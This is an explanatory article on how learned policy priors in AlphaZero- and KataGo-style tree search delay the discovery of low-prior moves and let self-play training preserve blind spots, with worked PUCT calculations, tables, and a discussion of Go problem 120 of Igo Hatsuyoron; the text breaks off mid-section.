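# How learned policy priors bias and limit the search meant to correct them

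## What is a policy prior, and how does tree search use it?

AlphaZero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games better than the strongest humans. Each combines a neural network, trained on games the program played against itself, with a tree search that uses the network to look ahead at possible continuations. Before the search begins, the network gives every available move in the position a probability, and these probabilities are called the policy prior. The search then examines mostly the moves with a high prior, and often settles on a better move than the network would have picked alone. But if the network mistakenly gives a good move a low prior, the search can neglect that move and fail to correct the mistake.

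Earlier game programs had this problem to a lesser degree or not at all. Plaat's (2026) textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play*, describes how researchers from the 1950s on assumed that a program must try all moves, because a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search dropped that rule. It samples moves and deliberately misses some, and in Go it worked much better than exhaustive search. DeepMind added neural networks to it in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned without any human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo, an open-source relative built by David Wu, overtook a comparable Facebook program with about a fiftieth of the computation.

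### The rules of Go that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically receives 7.5 extra points for playing second.

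A group lives if the opponent can never fill its last liberty. Usually this means that the group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An enemy stone in one eye would have no liberties, while the other eye would keep the group on the board, so the opponent can never fill both. If a surrounded group has only one eye, the opponent can fill the liberties outside, then play into the eye and capture the group. Sometimes two rival groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes. They then race to capture each other, and the side that runs out of liberties first usually loses.

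Counting liberties is easy for a small clump of stones and harder for a chain that winds across the board or closes into a ring. These programs use convolutional networks, which build up a reading of the board from small neighbourhoods. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, notes that liberties suit such networks because a liberty depends only on adjacent points. Patterns that span the board suit them less well. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that may run from one side of the board to the other, much later in training than other basics, although they are among the first things human players are taught. Wu added layers to KataGo that pool information from the whole board, because convolution alone has a limited reach.

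### Why there is a prior at all

An empty Go board offers 361 moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170 and the typical number of choices per turn at roughly 250. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Spread evenly over an empty board, that would give each opening move about two simulations, and there are already about 130,000 pairs of a move and a reply. Unguided search is impractical at this scale, and the prior makes it workable by steering it away from most moves. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, and lost none of their 100 games. This selectivity makes the search strong, but it can also hide a good move.

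### What the network supplies

Write s for a position and a for a move. The network is a function f with adjustable parameters θ, and it returns two things at once:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The vector p is the policy prior. In Go it has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The number v is the value estimate, the network's prediction of the game's outcome from this position. AlphaZero scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player to move, so a v of 0.2 means that player has a slight advantage.

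Neither output involves looking ahead in the tree. The search does that, using p to help choose which moves to examine and v to evaluate the positions it reaches.

### One visit, step by step

The search grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores the visit count N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) and the prior P(s,a). A visit is one pass through the tree, called a simulation in the AlphaGo papers and a playout by Wu. Each visit has four steps.

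Each simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score under a rule described below, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position to the tree, with all its legal moves at a visit count of zero. The network evaluates the new position once, giving priors for those moves and a value estimate v. The program then backs v up along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found beneath it. The sign of v flips at every turn because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020, *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*).

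Unless the tree reaches a finished game, the search uses the network's estimate of the result instead of playing the game out. In competition, the program plays the move with the most visits once the visit budget runs out.

### The PUCT rule

The selection rule goes by the name PUCT. At each position it picks the move that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(s,a) is the prior, N(s,a) is the number of visits to that move, and N(s) is the total number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much weight the second term, the bonus, gets relative to the first. KataGo uses c = 1.1. Czech and colleagues start c at 2.5 and let it grow with the number of visits, but so slowly that 800 visits add only about 0.04.

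A move's bonus falls each time the search visits it and rises slowly each time the search visits another move. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the search at first prefers moves with high priors and low visit counts, and in the long run prefers moves with high values. If all moves have the same Q, the rule keeps P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)) roughly level across moves, so the search distributes visits in proportion to the prior, and only differences in Q can change that distribution.

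A move with no visits has no average value, so the program has to assume one. AlphaGo Zero sets Q = 0, the value of an even game. KataGo starts from the average value of the parent position and subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried, which is about 0.17 if those moves hold 70 percent of the prior. Czech and colleagues treat an untried move as a loss, −1. The more pessimistic the assumption, the later a move with a small prior gets its first visit.

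### Six visits by hand

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The constant c is 1, and untried moves have a value of 0. Evaluating the root counts as its first visit, so N(s) starts at 1. In AlphaGo Zero's version, N(s) sums only the visits to the moves, so every move's bonus would start at zero and the first choice would be a tie. The last column gives invented value estimates from the perspective of the player choosing the move.

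| Visit | √N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | A | +0.10 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.595 | 0.354 | 0.071 | A | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.732 | 0.354 | 0.433 | 0.087 | B | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.417 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | +0.10 |
| 5 | 2.236 | 0.391 | 0.330 | 0.112 | A | 0.00 |
| 6 | 2.449 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.122 | B | +0.15 |

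On the third visit, the search switches from A to B. Two visits to A have lowered its average to −0.05 and its bonus to 0.70 × 1.732 / 3 = 0.404, for a score of 0.354. B has no visits, so its score is its full bonus, 0.25 × 1.732 = 0.433. By the end, A has four visits with an average of 0.00 and B has two with an average of 0.10. A few more visits may well make B the first choice, correcting the network's prior preference for A as the search is meant to do.

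After six visits, the search has not tried C. The network gave C a prior of 5 percent, and C's score has risen slowly from 0.050 to 0.122. Even if C is a forced win, the search has computed nothing that shows whether C is good. When the search tries C depends on C's prior and on how well the other moves keep scoring. If untried moves counted as losses, the search would not have tried B either, and A would have received all six visits.

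### Where the rule comes from

Prior-weighted selection is older than AlphaGo. Rosin studied it in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (2009), and the AlphaGo Zero paper cites the 2011 journal version for PUCT. In Rosin's setup, a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown payoffs. Before the first pull, a predictor gives each machine a weight, and the weights sum to one. His motivating example was computer Go, where the machines are moves and the predictor is an imperfect position evaluator. He measured regret, the gap between what the gambler earns over n pulls and what the best machine would have paid.

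Without a predictor, the standard UCB1 method keeps worst-case regret to the order of √(K n log n) for K machines and n pulls. Rosin's method uses a predictor and achieves the order of (1/M) √(n log n), where M is the weight the predictor gives the best machine, so its bound depends on the quality of the prediction instead of the number of machines. Ignoring constants, Rosin's bound is better when M exceeds 1/√K and worse when M is below it. For 361 moves, that threshold is 1/19, or about 5 percent. These numbers don't apply to Go programs that use PUCT, because Rosin's formula differs from PUCT in subtracting a penalty that grows as the weight shrinks. However, the performance of PUCT also depends on the weight given to the best move.

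### The training loop

The network starts with random parameters, so its priors and values are useless at first. It improves by playing against itself. In each position, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 visits and used the result to choose its move; AlphaZero used 800 visits. Random noise on the priors at the root and some randomness in choosing among the searched moves varied the games. After each game, the program stored one training example for every position, consisting of the position s, a policy target π and a value target z.

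The policy target comes from the visit counts at the root:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all moves b, and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, each move's target is its share of the visits. When τ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the most visited move. In the worked example at τ = 1, the target is 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. Training would raise B's prior, lower A's slightly, and lower C's from 5 percent even though the search never visited C.

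The value target z is the final result of the game, +1 or −1 in Go, from the perspective of the player to move. All positions in a game share the same result, so there is far less independent information for learning the value than for learning the policy. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) argue in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that this slows value learning, as does Wu.

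Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's prior equals the policy target. The third, with a small constant k, discourages large parameters. The adjusted network guides the next searches, which produce the next targets, and so on. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. Its training in Go took 21 million games and 34 hours. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) still uses PUCT and visit-count targets in its AlphaZero runs.

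### Policy improvement and compiled knowledge

A policy is any rule for choosing moves. The prior alone is one policy, and the visit shares after a search are another, usually much stronger. Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a policy improvement operator. Training the prior to match these shares gives each new search a better starting point.

Trudeau and Bowling note that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. In the worked example, the search shifted towards B because the positions after B got better values. If the network had overvalued those positions, the search would have shifted towards a blunder. The AlphaZero paper argues that averaging over many positions lets individual errors cancel, whereas a conventional chess search passes the largest error up to the root. But errors cancel only when they point in different directions, so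 if the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, averaging won't remove the error.

The AlphaGo Zero paper also describes the training step as projecting the search's policy back into the network. The network learns to approximate in one evaluation what the search took 1,600 visits to find. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 75 percent of the time, AlphaGo Zero with search reached 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move had the highest prior, reached only 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, rate KataGo's network without search at about the level of a top-100 European player.

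Compiled knowledge of this kind is fast to use, but it doesn't include the reasoning behind it. A training example records the position, the visit shares and the result, but not the search tree, which contains the replies that refuted one move and the sequence that made another work. The network may rebuild some of that reasoning internally, since it has to handle new positions, but the policy loss measures only how closely its probabilities match the visit shares. A prior of 5 percent on C therefore doesn't show whether earlier searches refuted moves like C many times or rarely examined them.

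## How much search does it take to overturn a low prior?

After six visits in the worked example, the search had not tried move C, which had a prior of 5 percent. Under PUCT it would eventually have tried C, but the wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior, so the search takes about a hundred times as long to try a move with a tenth of the prior.

### The first visit

Suppose one move in a position, the leader, has received nearly all the visits and another has received none. Let Q₁ be the leader's average value, q₀ the value the program assumes for an untried move, and p the untried move's prior. The bonus has to make up the gap D = Q₁ − q₀.

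The untried move has a visit count of zero, so the denominator of its bonus is 1 and its score is

q₀ + c · p · √N

where N is the number of visits to the position. The denominator of the leader's bonus has grown almost as fast as N, so that bonus is close to zero and the leader's score is close to Q₁. The search therefore picks the untried move once c · p · √N exceeds D, which happens at about

N = (D / (c · p))²

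With c = 1 and D = 0.2, a move with a prior of 1 percent gets its first visit after about 400 visits to the position. At 0.1 percent it takes 40,000, and at 0.01 percent it takes 4 million.

A gap of 0.2 is realistic because KataGo's penalty for untried moves, described above, is nearly 0.2 when the moves already tried hold nearly all the prior. With that gap and KataGo's c of 1.1, the search would first try the 1 percent move after about 330 visits.

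The same formula gives the smallest prior that a budget can reach, D / (c√N). For the 800 visits per move that AlphaZero used in training, that is 0.7 percent. At most 141 of Go's 362 moves can have a prior that high, and usually far fewer do, because a few moves hold most of the probability. Smaller budgets are common in research. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which a language model wrote and revised search programs for 50 games. The candidate programs got 40 visits per move in chess and 80 in Go on a 9 × 9 board, because 1,000 visits per move in a game like shogi would have made one evaluation match last more than ten hours. By the formula, a budget of 40 visits cannot reach any move with a prior below about 3 percent.

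### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores the leader's own bonus. Keeping it, and writing P₁ for the leader's prior, the condition for a first visit becomes

c · p · √N = D + c · P₁ / √N

This correction matters in short searches but is small in long ones. In the worked example, C should have had its first visit after four visits according to the simple formula with D = 0.1, but it was still unvisited after six. If A and B had kept their averages of 0.00 and 0.10, C would first have been visited on the 22nd or 23rd visit.

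The formula also treats c as a constant, although many programs let it grow. Czech and colleagues use a schedule adapted from AlphaZero:

c(N) = c₀ + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

Over hundreds of thousands of visits, this more than triples a c that started at 1. The table shows each correction separately for D = 0.2. The middle column assumes the leader has a prior of 0.9.

| Prior of the untried move | Simple formula | With the leader's bonus | With c growing from 1 |
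|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 570 | 385 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 41,800 | 15,800 |
| 0.01% | 4,000,000 | 4,020,000 | 286,000 |

The growing c shortens the longest waits considerably, and a strong program can reach 286,000 visits in several seconds. The growth in c does little for programs that search only a few hundred or a few thousand positions per move.

D also depends on the value that a program assumes for untried moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that major programs have never had a standard choice, and that the choice has sometimes gone undocumented. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) adds that Facebook's ELF used the best average among the moves already tried. The next table compares four of these assumptions in a position where the leading move averages 0.5, with c = 1.

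| Value assumed for an untried move | Gap D | First visit at a 1% prior | First visit at a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far | 0 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| KataGo's reduced average | about 0.2 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Even game, 0 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| Loss, −1 | 1.5 | 22,500 | 2,250,000 |

When D is zero, only the leader's bonus keeps the search from trying the untried move. Any positive gap makes the search narrower than the prior. Czech and colleagues treat untried moves as losses and partly compensate with a c of at least 2.5, which divides the figures in the last row by more than six.

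AlphaGo Zero gives every untried move a fixed value of 0. When a player is winning, D is large, so the search looks at few alternatives. A program is therefore slowest to examine its own surprising moves when it is ahead. When a player is losing, D is negative because any untried move looks better than the leader, so the search tries everything. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes both as faults, because trying too few moves makes the search miss good ones and trying every move makes it shallow.

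In all these calculations, N is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises. At the root that is the whole search, but deeper in the tree it may be a small fraction of the search.

### Two unlikely moves in a row

Many winning lines need more than one surprising move. Suppose the first has a prior of 1 percent, the opponent makes the expected reply, and the line then needs another 1 percent move to work. The first move looks like a mistake until the search finds the second.

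*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a small one-player game that shows why. Going left ends the game with a payoff of 1. Going right leads to a second choice between payoffs of −3 and 2. Right is the better first move because the player can then choose the payoff of 2. But if the player gives both second choices equal weight, going right averages −0.5 and looks worse than going left. With a prior of 1 percent on the good second choice, the average would be −2.95.

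The number of visits to the first move follows from PUCT. Suppose its average stays D below the leader's. The rule gives it another visit whenever its score reaches the leader's, so over time the two scores stay about level, and its visit count n satisfies

1 + n = c · p · √N / D

With c = 1, p = 0.01 and D = 0.2, the first move receives about √N / 20 visits. The position after the opponent's reply needs 400 visits before the search tries the second move there. That requires √N = 8,000, or N = 64 million.

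The number of visits needed at the root grows with the square of the number needed further down, so multiplying the two waits of 400 gives a total, 160,000, that is 400 times too low. If the opponent's expected reply received only half of the visits to the first move, the first move would need 800 visits instead of 400, and the total would rise to 256 million. A line with three successive 1 percent moves would take about 1.6 × 10^18 visits, or roughly 650,000 years at AlphaZero's chess speed of 80 thousand positions a second. Letting c grow from 1 on the schedule above reduces the two-move line to about 1.9 million visits and the three-move line to about 3.6 trillion, which is still too many to be practical.

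*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) proves that this squaring can occur even when the priors are neutral. Its example is a chain of choices between stopping and going on. In a chain of 20 steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step, but going on to the end gives 1. Both choices have a prior of one half at every step. At each step, going on looks slightly worse than stopping until the search reaches the end of the chain.

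They show that under AlphaZero's rule, the number of visits to each position in this chain must be at least a constant times the square of the number of visits to the next. Substituting 0.2 for their gap and 0.01 for their prior turns their inequality into the calculation that gave 64 million. For 20 steps and a c of 4, their formula requires at least 2^256 visits, about 10^77. The paper prints 2^2048 for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula, but no computer could make either number of visits. Trying every sequence of choices would take about a million visits.

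Orseau and Munos designed the chain to mislead the search at every step. They note that the bound wouldn't apply to a program that remembers finished games and doesn't revisit them, so they assume an infinite tree. Real programs can have such a memory. For example, Czech and colleagues add a solver that marks a position as won, drawn or lost once the search has proved it, and then stops visiting lost positions. This helps with a forced checkmate a few moves away, but it helps much less in Go, where a search in the middle of a game rarely reaches the end.

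### Visit shares as a compromise with the prior

Even after the search has tried a move, the prior still affects what share of the visits the move gets. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows that the distribution of visits across moves under PUCT approximates the one that maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior.

Frankston and Howard give a short derivation. Every visit lowers the bonus of the move that receives it, so the search keeps pushing the scores of all moves towards a common level, u. Write y(a) for a move's share of the visits. If the 1 in the denominator is small enough to ignore, the bonus equals λ · P(a) / y(a), where λ = c / √N. Setting every score equal to u gives

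y(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

The level u has to lie above the best Q and make the shares add up to 1, and only one number does both.

These shares also maximise

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average value of moves chosen according to the shares. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from the prior and is zero when they are equal. The weight λ on this penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the prior.

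Search adds visits one at a time, so the visit shares only approximate this solution. Grill and colleagues prove that if the values stay fixed, no move's share differs from the solution by more than (A − 1) / (A + N), where A is the number of moves and N is the number of visits. With two moves and 10,000 visits, this bound is about 0.01 percentage points.

A case with two moves shows how strong the penalty is. The network gives the first move a prior of 0.999 and the second a prior of 0.001. The first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the second is better. Suppose that the search knows both values from the start, without spending any visits to find them. With c = 1, the formula gives these shares:

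| Visits N | Penalty weight λ | Share of the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 90% |

At a weight of λ = 0.1, the better move gets only 3 percent of the visits, even though the search doesn't have to estimate its value. Once λ falls below the difference in value between the two moves, here 0.1, the better move's share is close to 1 − λ / 0.1, and its prior hardly matters.

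If the value of every move were known, the search would therefore overcome a prior of 0.1 percent within a few hundred visits. A real search has to visit the second move to find that it is worth 0.6. If it assigns the untried move a value of 0.3, D is 0.2 and the search first tries the move after about 40,000 visits. Most of the delay comes from the wait for the first visit, and little of it from the prior's effect once the move's value is known.

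The formula also explains why small searches stay close to the prior. With KataGo's c of 1.1, λ is 0.11 after 100 visits, so a difference of 0.05 between two moves has little effect on the search when the better one has a low prior. Wu observed in practice that searches of the size suited to training the value estimate usually don't depart much from the prior.

### Why finding the move isn't enough

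Visit shares respond slowly to new values. In the two-move case, the second move gets its first visit at 40,000, when its share under the formula should already be about 95 percent. From then on its score is above the leader's, so it receives every visit. But the program plays the move with the most visits, and the second move needs another 40,000 to catch up, which doubles the length of the search. Czech and colleagues shorten this delay by also comparing the average values of the two most visited moves, which would save about 8,000 visits in this case.

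Grill and colleagues measured the effect of the delay in a scaled-down version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches using a learned model of the game. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution of the formula when the program searched, chose moves and trained. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better than the original at 5 visits per move. The two were comparable from about 24 visits, and the modified program was only slightly better at 50. Visit counts are therefore a poor summary of a short search, though the exact solution can't include the value of a move that the search never tried.

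Average values also change slowly. Suppose the leading move has 10,000 visits with an average of 0.5, and the search then finds a reply that refutes it, so that every later visit returns −1. The average falls to 0.3 after about 1,540 more visits and to 0 after 5,000. If the best alternative averages 0.3, the search turns to it after the first 1,540. But the refuted move now has more than 11,500 visits, and the alternative has to pass that number before the program will play it. After finding the refutation, the program may therefore need up to about 13,000 more visits to change its move.

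This calculation is optimistic because the search must also shift its visits towards the refutation in the position after the leading move. If the refutation has a low prior there, the same formula determines when it is first visited. A program can therefore lose to a surprising reply for the same reason it misses a surprising move of its own. Czech and colleagues' solver removes this delay only when it can prove that the refuted move loses.

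A first visit may also fail to correct a low prior, because the network that assigned the prior also evaluates the resulting position. If it misjudges that position too, the search gets a low value and favors other moves. Suppose a move with a prior of 0.1 percent gets its first visit at 40,000 total visits, and the network's value estimate puts it 0.5 below the leader. The score now divides the bonus by 2, so the move doesn't get a second visit until c · p · √N / 2 reaches 0.5, which is at a million total visits.

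In the experience of Czech and colleagues, PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluation was misleading. Wu saw a similar problem in informal tests of the random noise that KataGo adds to its priors in training. Even when the noise led the search to try a good move, a bad first evaluation could stop the search from visiting it again. More visits help if they reach the end of the game or positions that the network judges correctly, but a low first estimate delays those visits.

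### Infinite search and affordable search

With unlimited visits, the search would eventually try every move with a prior above zero, because an untried move's bonus grows without limit while values stay between −1 and 1. Since D can't exceed 2, the longest wait under the simple formula is (2 / (c · p))² visits. With c = 1, that is 40,000 visits for a 1 percent move and 400 million for a 0.01 percent move. A move with a prior of exactly zero would get no bonus, and the search might never try it.

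Trying every move doesn't guarantee that the search settles on the best one. UCT, the older rule without a prior, has been proven to do so in the limit of infinite visits. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, points out that nobody has presented a complete proof for PUCT. Its bonus shrinks faster with a move's visits than UCT's does, and researchers generally assume that its inventors arrived at it by experiment. Czech and colleagues cite the 2002 analysis of the older rule as a guarantee for PUCT too, but that analysis concerned a different formula, so Weichart's account is more careful. The result of Grill and colleagues gives PUCT a justification after the fact, because the penalty for leaving the prior fades as visits accumulate.

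A guarantee that holds in the limit may be of little use in practice, because a search can end before it reaches the behavior the guarantee describes. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), which introduced the chain that Orseau and Munos later used, showed that UCT visits every position infinitely often but may still need an astronomical number of visits before it first finds the best line.

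Czech and colleagues used a machine with a single consumer graphics card that made about 17,000 network evaluations a second. At that rate, 40,000 visits take 2.4 seconds, 4 million take about 4 minutes, and the 64 million needed for two successive 1 percent moves take about an hour. Their program also kept the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next, so in the chess variant crazyhouse, at five seconds per move, its trees held between 100,000 and 800,000 positions. A program like this can therefore find a single move with a prior of 0.1 percent in a practical amount of time, provided that the network evaluates the move properly once the search reaches it.

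*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case results like these don't explain why tree search works so well in games like Go with a limited number of visits. The objection is fair, because the long waits occur only where the network gives the right move a very low prior, and a well-trained network seldom does that in ordinary positions. AlphaGo Zero's search added more than 2,000 Elo points to its network, which would be hard to explain if good moves usually had priors of 0.01 percent. The waits matter more if positions with such low priors on the right move arise often, or if an opponent can steer the game towards them.

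## Why does training on its own searches preserve a network's blind spots?

When a network gives a move a low prior, the search visits that move rarely or never. The visit shares become the policy target, so training tends to teach the next network to give the move a low prior again. This is usually helpful, because most moves with low priors are bad and not worth visiting. But a good move that the search never visits gets a target of zero, just as an unvisited bad move does. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* lists this as a weakness of visit counts, since the target can only improve for moves that the search has tried at least once.

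### The loop over four rounds of training

Suppose two positions each have a leading move worth 0.5 and a better move worth 0.6. The better move has a prior of 1 percent in one position and 0.5 percent in the other, and the leading move has the rest. The search makes 800 visits, c is 1, and the program assigns untried moves a value of 0.3. After each round, training moves each move's prior halfway to its share of the visits. The values stay fixed.

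| Round | Prior, starting at 1% | Visits out of 800 | Prior, starting at 0.5% | Visits out of 800 | Search length needed for a first visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 220 | 0.5% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 14% | 570 | 0.25% | 0 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 43% | 660 | 0.125% | 0 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 63% | 720 | 0.06% | 0 | 106,000 |

The move that starts with a prior of 1 percent gets its first visit after about 580 visits. Its value of 0.6 beats the leader's 0.5, so it receives the remaining 220. Its policy target is therefore 27.5 percent, which raises its prior to 14 percent in the next round, and the search then finds it almost at once. The move that starts at 0.5 percent gets no visits, so each round its prior halves and the search needed to find it becomes almost four times as long. With this budget, the search finds the move only if its prior starts above about 0.83 percent. The two priors differ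 by a factor of 2 in the first round and by a factor of about 1,000 in the fourth.

Extra search therefore helps most in early rounds. A search of slightly more than 2,000 visits would have found the second move in the first round, but by the third round it would have been far too small to find it.

Real training is less rigid than this. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which gives some neglected moves a visit; the next section examines how well that works. The network also uses the same parameters for every position, so if similar moves succeed elsewhere, a neglected move's prior can rise enough for the search to try it, without any earlier visits in this position. A single missed move is therefore unlikely to stay missed for long. A blind spot can last when the network misjudges the whole family of similar positions, because then none of them corrects the prior.

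### Three causes of a lasting blind spot

In the example, the search never tried the better move, but a search can also try a good move and abandon it because the value estimate is wrong. Suppose the move with a prior of 1 percent gets its first visit and the network evaluates the resulting position at 0.0 instead of 0.6. The move would get a second visit only after about 10,400 visits in total, so it ends the search with one visit out of 800. Its target is 0.125 percent and its next prior is 0.56 percent, which is too low for the search to try the move at all in the next round. Even if the value estimate has improved by then, the search doesn't use it, because it never evaluates the position.

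The network learns values from game results, so a wrong estimate of a move is most likely to improve if the program plays that move. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaZero chooses moves during training. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it. After that, it always plays the most visited move. A move with one visit out of 800 therefore has a 1 in 800 chance of being played early in the game and no chance later.

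Low priors and wrong values are separate faults, although each can lead to the other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows an AlphaZero position in which the network's policy picks a winning move while its value estimate predicts a loss. Raising that move's prior would not fix the value estimate. The paper also reports that AlphaZero played much worse without search, and concludes that training produces a policy just good enough for the search to play well, even though that policy can be far from the best one.

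The third cause is that the positions where the move matters hardly ever arise in self-play. The network therefore has almost no examples to learn from, and it extrapolates its priors and values in those positions from more common ones. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for rare shapes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* mentions that in some positions Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, could not tell that a large group was in atari, meaning that the group had one liberty left and the opponent could capture it on the next move. Strong chess programs also still fail on certain puzzles, most of which humans can solve, and Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the positions differ from those in training.

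Wu deliberately varied KataGo's training games so that the network could cope with positions that ordinary self-play would not produce. He reports that 5 percent of the games gave Black extra stones at the start, many were played on smaller boards, and the rules varied at random. This was still not enough for the Go problem described below.

### An experiment on what the search teaches

*When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a change to the priors during self-play remains in the network afterwards. The study trained small AlphaZero programs for full-board Go and for Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, on a 9 × 9 board. One group trained by ordinary self-play. In the other two, a hand-written module looked for urgent moves at the root of each search, such as blocking a line of stones in Gomoku or rescuing stones in atari in Go. For one of these groups,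 the module raised the priors of the urgent moves. For the other, whenever the module found moves needed to avoid losing at once, it restricted the search to those moves.

The module could affect the network only through the searches and the resulting games, because it didn't change the network's inputs, value output or training loss. After 40 rounds of training, the researchers switched the module off and gave every program positions that required a defensive move. They counted how often each program found a correct defence with a search of 32 visits.

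| Training and test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, module off in the test | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Urgent moves given higher priors, module off in the test | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Search restricted to urgent moves, module off in the test | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary self-play, module on in the test | 100% | 99.4% |

In the second and third rows, the loop helped the program. Higher priors led to more visits, which led to higher targets, and the network kept some of the resulting skill. In Go, the network's own prior on correct urgent moves rose from 0.3 percent to 24 percent in the group with restricted searches. The network learned almost as much from raised priors as from restricted searches, or slightly more in Gomoku, so the benefit didn't depend on removing the alternatives.

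With the module off, the network still lacked much of the skill, and what it had learned was narrow. In one Gomoku run, the program with ordinary training found 0 percent of the defences in new examples of familiar patterns, while the program with restricted training found 17.3 percent. On patterns absent from training, they found 3.2 percent and 4.5 percent respectively.

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways the module could have taught the network. It changed the policy targets in the positions the program searched, and it changed the moves the program played, which led to different positions. The experiment measured only the combined effect. To separate the two, the researchers propose collecting positions from guided and unguided games, computing targets for each set with and without the module, and training a network on each of the four combinations, but they didn't run this experiment.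 The answer affects the choice of remedy, because better searches help if the targets are at fault, while more varied games help if the program seldom reaches the right positions.

The programs were also weak. The Go networks played only about 1,300 games each, so the 0.6 percent figure is little evidence about a program like KataGo. Each result combines three runs from different random starting points, which the researchers consider too few to credibly estimate the variation between runs. The gains in Go are probably too large to be due to chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

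### Training from inside Igo Hatsuyoron 120

A project with a much stronger program started self-play from positions that self-play normally misses. Many players consider problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, the hardest ever composed. It covers the whole board and contains a very unusual race between groups, in which one side has a string of more than a dozen stones in atari but the opponent loses the race by capturing it too early. Players have studied the problem for centuries, and there are published books about it.

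Wu described his attempt in 2019 on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. As far as he knew, all earlier programs, including his own, had failed almost completely on the problem, missing many of the key moves. What they had learned about Go in general was too imprecise for fights in which a single liberty could decide the result. Wu later told Go Magic that a program trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" on this problem, because such a race hardly ever arises in ordinary games.

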